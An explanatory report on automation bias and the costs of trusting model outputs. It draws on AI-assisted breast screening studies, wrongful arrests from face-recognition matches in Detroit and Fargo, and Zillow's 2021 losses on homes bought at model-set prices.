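A missed cancer may go undetected until the woman notices symptoms. Doctors call a cancer that appears between a normal screening result and the next appointment an interval cancer. Such cancers are typically more aggressive, according to a Lund University statement in Northeast Herald's *Fewer hidden tumors?*, and they have a higher death rate than cancers found at screening. Some grow after the screening, so an interval cancer doesn't prove that a radiologist made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists reviewed the earlier images of Swiss women with interval cancers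 and found no abnormality in 68.9% of cases.

A needless recall usually does less harm than a missed cancer. Most women without cancer complete their tests within two weeks. For every 1,000 women it screened, the German programme recalled about 36 in whom it found no cancer, and about four of those had a biopsy. The months lost to a missed cancer can't be recovered, but needless recalls are far more common, so their harm adds up.

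The harm from a missed cancer also varies. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which AI and human readers had disagreed. The cancers that AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that human readers missed. This small sample suggests that a radiologist who wrongly dismisses an AI warning may miss a larger tumour than one who wrongly trusts an AI all-clear.

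Correct advice can also do harm. Some cancers would never have caused symptoms in a woman's lifetime, and finding one (overdiagnosis) can lead to treatment she did not need. The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells remain inside the milk ducts. A radiologist who follows an accurate AI warning about such a lesion has relied on the AI appropriately by every definition given so far, yet the patient may be worse off.

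### When the advice is wrong

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions, each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast findings. The first 10 suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

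The table shows how often readers chose the correct category. The numbers of readers come from the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Experience | Readers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
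| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Given 12 wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers got two or three of the cases right on average, and very experienced readers got five or six. Inexperienced readers were also significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated how serious the images were.

The experiment can't show how many of these errors the advice caused, because everyone saw suggestions on every image and there is no record of how well they read without them. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always mean a wrong recall decision. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than AI systems make in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

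A later experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), fills the largest of these gaps. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, each judged 60 cases without AI, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 cases in which it had raised a false alarm.

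On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about 10 of the 14 cancers to between five and six. On the false alarms, their median specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking also showed that readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on cancers the AI had missed, at 0.44 times per second compared with 0.47.

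These readers coped well with the AI's false alarms but badly with its failures to flag a cancer. A false alarm points to a particular spot, which an experienced radiologist can examine and recognize as harmless. When the AI flags nothing, she has no particular spot to check and must search the whole image as carefully as if she had no AI. Experience therefore protects least against missed cancers, which do the most harm. Lay participants in the earlier experiments also resisted wrong advice better when they could check it.

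The result needs a larger test, since only 10 people took part, they had little practice with AI, and all of them read the cases without it first. But a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found that experienced readers were similarly able to dismiss false alarms. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of scans unremarkable, down from 63.3%. The share stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers.

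It may also matter whether radiologists form an opinion before they see the AI's answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays first. After they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. Those losses are much smaller than the gaps in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, although the tasks and measures differ. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane recommends forming an opinion before opening the AI output. The German safety net enforces that order, but radiologists see the "normal" tag before they form an opinion.

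### When radiologists overrule the AI

In PRAIM, radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI software. At least one of the two did so for 260,739 women. The safety net's results for those women were as follows:

| Stage | Women | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Images triggered the safety net | 3,959 | 15.2 |
| Radiologist saw a prompt | 2,233 | 8.6 |
| Radiologist accepted the prompt | 1,077 | 4.1 |
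| Programme recalled the woman | 541 | 2.1 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 | 0.8 |

Many triggers produced no prompt because the radiologist had already judged the images suspicious. When a prompt did appear, radiologists accepted it 48% of the time. About 38% of the recalls that followed led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would have missed these 204 cancers without the prompts. That may be slightly overstated, since the other radiologist might have spotted some of them independently.

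Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 prompts. Eisemann and colleagues don't know how many of the women in those cases had cancer, and planned to use two to three years of follow-up to find out. If cancer were as common among them as among the women whose prompts radiologists accepted, radiologists would have missed 219 cancers by rejecting the prompts. That estimate is probably far too high, because radiologists presumably accepted the most convincing prompts.

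Nobody can say whether the radiologists were too sceptical overall until follow-up results show how many of the rejected prompts marked a real cancer. Suppose 2% did, and that the consensus conference would have recalled half of all the women whose prompts were rejected, as it did after accepted prompts. Suppose also that this half included everyone with cancer. Accepting every prompt would then have found 23 more cancers and caused about 557 needless recalls, or 24 for each cancer. If 10% of the rejected prompts marked a cancer, there would be only four needless recalls per cancer.

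Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied images from 220 women whose correct diagnoses they already knew. Of these women, 85 had cancer. Four radiologists reviewed first readings by either an AI or another radiologist. They dismissed 13 correct cancer warnings, all from the AI. Most of these cancers were small or subtle, with a median size of 11 mm.

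The same reviewers also had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first reading when it came from the AI rather than a human. Their suspicion of the AI was partly justified, because it raised more false alarms than the human first readers. But that suspicion also led them to reject correct warnings along with false ones. Sossavi and colleagues cite similar evidence from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish screening study in which consensus discussions gave AI warnings less weight than warnings from radiologists.

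Radiologists in PRAIM also overruled the "normal" tag. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women whose images had the tag and found cancer in 20. That is about 94 needless recalls for each cancer, compared with fewer than two for each cancer found through an accepted prompt. In some of these cases, only one of the two radiologists was using the AI software. On these figures, overruling the tag does more good than harm only if missing a cancer is more than about 94 times as bad as a needless recall.

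The tag may also have made radiologists less careful. They spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 seconds on the rest. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce needless recalls by exploiting automation bias. Radiologists found 12.9 cancers per 100,000 tagged examinations in the AI group and 23.3 in the control group, where neither radiologist used the AI software to file a report. Over-reliance could explain part of that gap, but the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of its tagged women (1.23% compared with 1.08%). The comparison also includes only 45 cancers, and the groups were not randomly assigned.

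### Whether AI support does harm overall

Good software can still disappoint in practice. Pesapane recalls that clinics in the United States widely adopted an earlier technology, computer-aided detection, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the expected benefit. A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether the mistakes AI prevents outweigh those it causes.

In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, when cancers that appeared later are counted as missed. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AI-supported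 screening required about 44% less reading work.

The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more interval cancers, which appear between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41), though AusDoc called it a 12% cut in its headline. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did, as the results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. There were fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 compared with 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 compared with 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only descriptively.

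The next table shows both studies' results on the same scale. A needless recall is one that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. Sánchez reports the MASAI figure for needless recalls, which comes from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. The PRAIM figures are statistically adjusted.

| Per 1,000 women | MASAI, without AI | MASAI, with AI | PRAIM, without AI | PRAIM, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
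| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 1.76 | 1.55 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Needless recalls | 15 | 15 | 32.6 | 30.7 |

PRAIM's finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on an adjustment for differences between the two groups of women. The groups differed because some radiologists used the AI software for examinations with a "normal" tag and switched to their old software for the others. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, and the control group had 6.0 cancers and 38.4 recalls. Eisemann and colleagues tested the adjustment in several ways. Some of them work for Vara. MASAI is stronger evidence because it used random assignment.

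In both studies, the AI group found more cancers without more needless recalls, so it did better however the two errors are weighted. The weighting changes only the size of its advantage. If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, and every extra cancer found counts as a miss avoided, the AI group's advantage in PRAIM is equivalent to avoiding about 52 needless recalls per 1,000 women (50 for the extra cancer found and 1.9 for the recalls avoided). If a missed cancer is 200 times as bad, the equivalent is about 202.

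These results don't contradict Taib and colleagues' finding that readers do much worse when the AI misses a cancer. Screening finds about six cancers per 1,000 women. If the AI misses 13% of them, roughly the share that fell below the top score in the Norwegian study, it misses about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women. A 32-point drop in the readers' sensitivity on those cancers would then lead them to miss about 0.25 more per 1,000 women, or one for every 4,000 women screened. This calculation combines figures from different AI products, but it suggests why over-reliance can be severe in a test with many AI errors and still do less harm than the AI does good in a real programme.

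MASAI also can't isolate the effect of trust. Its two groups differed in the number of radiologists and in the use of AI, and the result is the net effect of every mistake the new system caused or prevented. A woman whose radiologist wrongly trusted a low score is worse off even if the programme as a whole finds more cancers.

### The harms that remain unmeasured

Neither study shows whether AI-supported screening saves lives. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez notes, and neither study measured how much anxiety the recalls caused.

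Overdiagnosis could change the balance most. AI-supported screening in MASAI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.21 fewer appeared before the next screening. The other 1.2 or so all count as successes in the sensitivity figure. They may be cancers that a later screening would have found, in which case the women gained time. But some might never have caused harm, in which case treatment injured women for no benefit.

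The evidence is mixed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that most of the extra cancers in MASAI were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. In PRAIM, however, DCIS made up 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, and the increase in invasive cancers was too small to distinguish from chance. Later screening rounds should show whether women in the AI groups go on to have fewer cancers.

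Long-term use of AI could also change how well radiologists read mammograms. No one has tested this on the scale of these trials, but Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without AI. Other changes over those months could explain the drop.

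Radiologists who have grown used to a reliable AI system might also not notice when a software update makes it worse, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns in an editorial quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. If such a fault made the AI miss half of all cancers, and readers' sensitivity fell by as much as Taib and colleagues measured, readers would miss about one more cancer per 1,000 women. That is as many as the additional cancers found in the AI group in PRAIM. Clauser recommends that each clinic regularly test its system on a separate set of images that represent its own patients.

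## Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

Face-recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with stored photographs. Police policies often tell detectives to treat a match as a lead and test it against other evidence, much as radiologists in the German screening programme check a case after a colleague accepts an AI prompt and before anyone recalls the woman. Testing and dropping a wrong lead takes detectives a few hours, and the innocent person may never hear about it. When detectives treat the match as proof of identity instead, that person can lose months of freedom, and sometimes a job or a home.

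### Why a search can return an innocent person

A detective starts with a "probe image", often a still from a security camera. The software scores how closely the image resembles each photograph in a database and lists the highest-scoring ones, and a person usually picks one of them. Police in St. Louis use a database of more than 250,000 mug shots, according to The Washington Post's investigation *Arrested by AI* (2025).

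A face-recognition search lists the people in the database who look most like the person in the probe image. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. Detroit police now print a warning about this on every match report. The report form, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), states that in such cases any result "will always be false".

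Suppose police run 1,000 searches, the culprit is in the database in only 500 of them, and the system always returns a top candidate. If it ranks the culprit first in 90% of the searches where he is present, 450 top candidates are guilty and 550 are innocent. Even software that ranked him first in all 500 of those searches would still return 500 innocent top candidates, because he is not in the database in the other 500.

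The harm depends on what police require before they arrest someone. Suppose a witness picks the top candidate out of a photo line-up 80% of the time if he is guilty and 60% of the time if he is an innocent lookalike. Suppose independent evidence, such as phone location data, supports 80% of the correct matches and 10% of the wrong ones.

| What police require before an arrest | Culprits arrested | Innocent people arrested |
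|---|---|---|
| The match alone | 450 | 550 |
| The match and a line-up | 360 | 330 |
| The match and independent evidence | 360 | 55 |

The percentages are invented, but a line-up is likely to be a weak check on a face-recognition match. In a fair line-up of six photos, a witness who is guessing picks an innocent suspect one time in six. After a face-recognition search, the suspect is in the line-up because he resembles the culprit, so an honest witness is likely to choose him even if he is innocent. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Washington Post that police may in effect "trick" a witness this way. The software and the witness make the same mistake because both rely on resemblance, much as two language models often give the same wrong answer.

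The person who picks from the list can be misled too. The Washington Post cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match when a computer put the print at the top of its list.

Real searches can be more or less reliable than the one in the example. Detroit's examiners can report that they found no lead, which removes some of the wrong candidates, but blurred or partly hidden faces make the ranking worse. Detroit police wrongly arrested Michael Oliver in 2019. His *Plaintiff’s First Amended Complaint* (2021) quotes the city's police chief as estimating that the software would misidentify people 96% of the time. The estimate was rough, and Oliver's lawyers had an incentive to quote it because it supported his case.

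### Robert Williams in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a Shinola store. Michigan's face-recognition software had returned hundreds of possible matches for the thief in the store's video, and a trained state examiner had chosen Williams's photograph. According to the Washington Post, she later testified that she "loved" the match in his facial hair, lips and cheeks.

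The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, said in its *First Amended Complaint* (2023) that the matching photo came from a driving licence that had expired years before. Detective Donald Bussa put Williams's current licence photo in a line-up with five others and showed it to a security consultant for Shinola, who picked Williams. The consultant had not been in the store during the theft and had never seen the thief in person. The lawsuit alleged that Bussa hid this when he asked for an arrest warrant, according to Courthouse News' *Man Falsely Arrested Because of Facial Recognition Software Error Sues Detroit*.

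The ACLU lawyers wrote that detectives took no statements from people who were in the store and collected no fingerprints or DNA. The detectives also did not find out that Williams was driving home from work, outside Detroit, at the time of the theft.

Officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters. He then spent 30 hours in an overcrowded, dirty cell, according to Open Casebook's *Excerpts from the Amended Complaint in Williams v. City of Detroit*. Several people had handled the match by then, but none had checked it against any evidence other than his appearance. The Michigan State Police told the Washington Post that it relies on investigators to corroborate its leads. In this case, the investigator used a witness who had not seen the crime, and the magistrate who signed the warrant allegedly didn't know that.

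Williams at first wanted only an apology and a change of policy, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). He sued in 2021 and settled in June 2024. Detroit admitted no liability but agreed to pay $300,000, as White reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). The city also accepted new rules, several of which address what went wrong in his case.

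| Problem in the Williams case | Rule in the settlement |
|---|---|
| Police sought a warrant on the strength of a match and a line-up | An arrest or warrant request needs further independent, reliable evidence |
| The match led straight to a line-up | A supervisor must first confirm that independent evidence points to the suspect |
| The witness had never seen the thief in person | Only people who saw the culprit in person may view a line-up |
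| An examiner chose the wrong face | Two examiners and a supervisor must agree on a lead |
| The warrant request allegedly left out important facts | The report of the match, with its warnings, must accompany the request |

The officer who runs a line-up also must not know which photo shows the suspect. Police may run face-recognition searches only for suspects in violent crimes and serious home invasions, so a shoplifting case like this one would not qualify. Two commanding officers must approve any arrest that follows a match, and an officer who breaks the rules faces dismissal. The threat of dismissal gives detectives a personal reason to check a match, since they otherwise bear little of the harm from a wrongful arrest. The court can enforce the agreement for four years.

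Detroit's rules go further than a warning. The ACLU of Maryland points out in a letter about police policy that police forces have long told officers a match is only a lead, and that officers had received such a warning in most of the known wrongful arrests. It is not yet clear whether Detroit's rules work better. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, an ACLU article by Yu and Wessler, lists 14 known US cases. The latest from Detroit dates from February 2023, before the settlement, but cases can take years to surface. One woman on the list went to jail in 2021, and the ACLU did not write to the police departments involved until 2026.

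### One match, two police departments

In April and May 2025, a woman with fake IDs withdrew money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo from one of the IDs through face-recognition software. The software returned a social-media picture of Angela Lipps, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. Lipps lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota.

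The two departments then used the match differently. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* describes a lawsuit in which Lipps's lawyers allege that West Fargo's investigator considered her as a suspect but did not seek a warrant. A Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, did seek one. If the lawsuit is right, the match did not harm Lipps while it was only a lead in West Fargo, but she lost her freedom once Fargo acted on it.

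Officers arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent more than three months in custody in Tennessee before her transfer to North Dakota, where she could not pay the $100,000 bail. Her lawyer there obtained bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Prosecutors learned of the records on 12 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Grandma Jailed for 5 Months After Facial Recognition Error*, and she left jail on Christmas Eve.

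Lipps had been in custody for 163 days, about 130 times as long as Williams. The match may not account for all of that time, because Gulf News notes that part of her detention in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations. Lipps says she lost her home, car and belongings while she was in jail. Her lawyers add in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* that she went without her medication and dentures.

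The evidence that freed Lipps already existed when police arrested her. Suppose a detective needs 10 hours, at $60 an hour, to request bank records, ask local police about a suspect's movements and compare her tattoos with the bank's video. The check costs $600. If a wrongful arrest costs a city $300,000, as Williams's did, checking every match pays for itself if it prevents one such arrest in every 500 checks. This calculation counts only the city's money, not the five months of her life that Lipps lost.

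In March 2026, Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted errors. His detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the bank's surveillance photos. He explained that the photo on a fake ID doesn't have to show the person who carries it. Even a perfect match might therefore have identified the wrong woman. After learning of the mistake, he sent the surveillance photos to a state database that he said the department should have used from the start (MPR News, 2026).

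The city still denies that it broke the law. Its lawyers say that detectives used the match alongside other methods, and that Heck did not present it as a positive identification. They also claim qualified immunity, a doctrine that protects officials from many damages claims. But they acknowledge that the department had no written policy on face recognition and gave officers no training in it, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. Lipps is seeking $10 million, and the city has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

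Fargo has since issued temporary rules under which only criminal investigators may use face recognition, a commander must approve and track each search, and only state or federal agencies may run the searches. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) lists five requirements, but none calls for independent evidence before an arrest, which is Detroit's central requirement. A state agency's search can still return an innocent person if the culprit is not in its database.

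People who pass on a match can also leave out the warning attached to it. Kimberlee Williams, who is on the ACLU's list, lived in Oklahoma when someone defrauded banks in Maryland. A bank investigator emailed the suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, and a recipient sent back her name after a face-recognition search. Yu and Wessler write that the bank told one county's police that the name came from face-recognition software, but told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her. She spent six months in jail and lost her job, although her social-media posts could have shown that she was in Oklahoma.

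### What the Washington Post found

The Washington Post identified 75 police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it led to arrests. Seventeen of those departments gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. Of the remaining 23, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. In one report, police called an unconfirmed result a "100% match".

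The 15 departments are 65% of the 23 with usable records, but that figure may not hold nationally. The departments were not a random sample, and those that refused to share records may behave better or worse. Clearview AI, one maker of the software, has told potential investors that 3,100 departments use its tools, so 23 is a very small share. The 65% figure counts departments rather than arrests, so it does not measure how often officers skip the checks.

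An arrest without independent evidence does not mean that police have the wrong person. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open when the article appeared. Some departments denied that they had arrested anyone on a match alone, but gave no records to support this.

The investigation found that police had wrongly arrested eight people. Prosecutors or courts dismissed all eight cases, and basic police work would probably have cleared most of the suspects before their arrest. Christopher Gatlin spent 16 months in jail over an assault on a security guard in the St. Louis area, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. The software had matched him to a blurred image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. The guard had a brain injury and said he remembered little. He first leaned towards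 another man's photo, but chose Gatlin's after a detective told him to imagine the men in stocking caps.

Jason Vernau's case shows that a correct match can also mislead. Software correctly identified him on video from a Miami bank, but he was there to cash a legitimate cheque on the same day as a fraud. A bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip, and Vernau spent three days in jail.

Seven of the eight were Black. Federal tests in 2019 found that some software misidentified Asian and Black people at up to 100 times the rate for white men. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* reports that the gap varies greatly between products and is now very small in the most accurate ones. A less biased system would spread wrong matches more evenly, but it would still produce them when the culprit is missing from the database.

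### What police gain from a match

Police credit face recognition with helping to solve many difficult cases. The best-known example is the investigation of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which led to more than 1,200 convictions. Face recognition wasn't responsible for all of them, since investigators also gathered phone location data and social-media posts. The case shows how useful the tool can be when police treat a match as a lead to investigate.

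According to The Washington Post, the software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos, but nobody has independently tested it as police use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list. Louis Kelly, the prosecutor in Florence, defends arrests based on an officer's own comparison of the photos. He told the newspaper that officers must be free "to use common sense and available methods".

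Ignoring a correct match can leave a dangerous person free. The harm depends on the crime, and a violent offender may attack someone else. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in the case of Robert Dillon describes a search for a man who had tried to lure a child under 12 at a Florida restaurant. Police would have been badly at fault if they had ignored a correct match. But according to the complaint, the software flagged the wrong man, so the seriousness of the crime also increased the harm from trusting the match.

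With the invented figures in the table above, requiring independent evidence as well as a match means arresting 90 fewer culprits and 495 fewer innocent people. Arresting on the match alone would then do less harm only if missing a culprit is more than 5.5 times as bad as arresting an innocent person. Someone might accept that weighting for murder, but hardly for shoplifting.

Even for murder, the 90 extra arrests would be worth less than they seem, because a match alone may not lead to a conviction. In Gatlin's case, the judge barred the guard's identification, which left prosecutors with no evidence. Detectives who find no support for a match can also keep it on file and return to it if new evidence appears.

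A wrongful arrest may also let the culprit escape. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks for a robbery in 2019, although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another suspect. The Washington Post found no sign that prosecutors ever charged that man. In such a case, accepting a wrong match harms the person jailed and also leaves the culprit free, as rejecting a correct match would.

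A face-recognition match is most valuable to police when other leads have failed, which is also when they have the least evidence to check it against. Detectives in Gatlin's case turned to the software only after months of studying video, visiting homeless shelters and questioning the victim.

More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of face recognition altogether, according to Yu and Wessler. A ban prevents every wrongful arrest of this kind, but police also lose every correct lead. Detroit's approach lets police use the leads they can support with other evidence. Indiana has written a similar protection into state law.

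### An unknown number of searches

Nobody knows how often a face-recognition search leads to a wrongful arrest, because the number of searches is often unknown. Most departments don't have to report their use of face recognition, and few keep records of it. When the Washington Post published its investigation, only seven states had laws that explicitly required police or prosecutors to disclose that use. Gatlin's charging papers stated that police had "identified" him, but not how.

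The number of wrongful arrests is uncertain too. By September 2026, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, put the known total at at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Sixteen wrongful arrests would be one per 6,250 searches if police had run 100,000 searches, or one per 625,000 if they had run 10 million. Neither rate would include people who never learned why police suspected them, or who pleaded guilty to a crime they did not commit.

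Detroit is one of the few places where the public could learn more. Its police must report every week how many face-recognition searches they ran and how many produced a lead. Under the settlement, they had to review every arrest and warrant that followed a lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and record what independent evidence supported it. If they found none, they had to tell the prosecutor.

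## Zillow's losses from buying homes at prices set by a model

A wrong face-recognition match usually harms one suspect, but a flaw in a pricing model can affect thousands of purchases before anyone corrects it. Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021 on homes it had bought at prices based on its own computer estimates. The loss fell on the company, its staff and its shareholders, while many of the people who sold homes to Zillow profited from the mistake.

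### From publishing estimates to paying them

Since 2006, Zillow has published the Zestimate, a computer estimate of a home's value. The company made its money from advertising and from referring customers to estate agents, so an estimate that was $20,000 too high might mislead a homeowner but would cost Zillow little. In April 2018, the company launched Zillow Offers in Phoenix and Las Vegas, buying homes for cash, repairing them and reselling them. It could now lose the $20,000 itself by overpaying for a home.

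The most detailed account of how Zillow set its prices comes from a lawsuit against it. Lawyers for a shareholder, Jeremy Jaeger, filed the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022). Their criticisms are allegations that no trial has tested, but much of the history comes from Zillow's own statements. They describe four steps:

1. The Zestimate usually supplied a starting price.
2. Human pricing analysts adjusted it.
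3. Other models forecast how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time.
4. After an inspection, Zillow subtracted the cost of repairs and made a final offer.

Zillow therefore had to predict what a home would sell for months later, which is harder than estimating its present value. It also left itself little room for error. It planned to earn its money from a transaction fee and aimed to keep its average return on the homes within 2% of breaking even, which is $8,000 on a $400,000 home.

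In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate as its first cash offer on some homes. By June, this applied to about 900,000 homes in 23 markets.

### Why the errors did not cancel out

A company can lose money by buying homes at a model's prices even if those prices are right on average, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose a company uses a model to price 15,000 homes, each worth $350,000, and offers those prices to the owners. Each price is equally likely to be 5% too low, exactly right or 5% too high, and sellers reject only the low offers.

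| Model's error | Offers made | Homes bought | Overpayment per home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% too low | 5,000 | 0 | None |
| Exactly right | 5,000 | 5,000 | $0 |
| 5% too high | 5,000 | 5,000 | $17,500 |

The average error across all the offers is zero, but the company overpays by an average of 2.5%, or $8,750 per home, on the 10,000 homes it buys, for a total of $87.5 million. Offers that are too high make up a third of all offers but half of the purchases. The expected-loss formula has to use the error rate among purchases.

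The highest bidder for something of uncertain value tends to be the one who most overestimated that value, which economists call the winner's curse. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) cites laboratory evidence that the winner's losses grow with the number of bidders. Zillow had at least three rivals that made instant offers, so a seller who compared offers would tend to pick the company that had overvalued the home most.

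Buying more homes makes the average loss per home more predictable but no smaller. The company could lower every offer by 5% of the home's value, which would remove the overpayment but halve the number of homes it buys. A less accurate model costs more even if it stays right on average. With errors of 10% in either direction, the overpayment doubles to $175 million.

Real sellers are less strict than those in the example. Some accept a low price for a quick and certain sale, which weakens the effect and gives the company a chance to make money.

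If the model also forecasts prices 3% too high across the whole market, the company loses another $105 million on 10,000 homes, and it would make the same mistake on the next 10,000.

Zillow checked the accuracy of its offers on homes it hadn't bought. In February 2021 its chief analytics officer, Stan Humphries, told Bloomberg television that when owners refused Zillow's offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price differed from the offer by less than 1%. Jeremy Wacksman, then chief operating officer, made a similar claim in March. If owners tend to refuse low offers, the refused offers should on average be lower than the eventual sale prices. If the two matched instead, the offers that owners accepted were probably too high. Some owners may have refused for reasons unrelated to price, so the comparison doesn't prove that Zillow was overpaying, but it was weak evidence that its purchases were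 safe.

### The rush to buy in 2021

The next table combines figures that Jaeger's lawyers took from Zillow's reports with the write-down and forecast in Zillow Group's results announcement. A write-down is a cut in the recorded value of something a company owns.

| Quarter | Homes bought | What Zillow reported |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2020 | 1,789 | 6.7% return on homes sold, before interest |
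| January to March 2021 | 1,856 | 5.5% return |
| April to June 2021 | 3,805 | 5.8% return |
| July to September 2021 | 9,680 | $304 million write-down |
| October to December 2021 | 8,594 | $240 million to $265 million of further losses expected |

The returns in the first three quarters were far above the 2% limit, partly because home prices had risen faster than Zillow expected. A company that pays 2.5% too much for a home can still profit if the market rises 5% before it sells. This apparent success also showed that Zillow's forecasts could be off by several percentage points, and the next error could just as easily cause a loss.

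Zillow's managers worried more about offering too little to attract sellers than about offering too much. A company loses cash when an owner accepts an offer that is too high, but only potential profit when an owner refuses a low one. But Zillow had promised rapid growth, so refusals mattered a great deal. Rich Barton, a co-founder who returned as chief executive in 2019, wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month by 2024. In early 2021, Zillow was behind both its own plan and the market leader, Opendoor.

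According to Jaeger's lawyers, Zillow responded with "Project Ketchup", a plan to catch up by adding money to its offers and deducting less for repairs. In the worked example, adding 7% to all 15,000 offers would raise even the lowest above what the homes are worth, so every owner would accept. The company would buy 15,000 homes instead of 10,000 and overpay by an average of $24,500 on each, raising its total overpayment from $87.5 million to $367.5 million.

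Some increase in Zillow's offers may have been reasonable, because the company had concluded that they were too low for a rising market. If the model's prices had been 7% too low on average, the same addition would only have corrected them. The dispute is about whether Zillow raised its offers too much.

Zillow stopped signing new contracts in October 2021, but it had already agreed to buy thousands more homes. It expected further losses, mostly from purchases in the last quarter, that made up almost half of the total. A check in the summer could have prevented many of these further losses, but by October it was too late to avoid most of them.

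### Whether analysts could overrule the price

Jaeger's lawyers quote a Wall Street Journal report that Zillow "routinely overruled" the analysts who confirmed home prices, automatically adding up to 7%. They also quote Bloomberg and Business Insider, which described employee warnings and similar increases.

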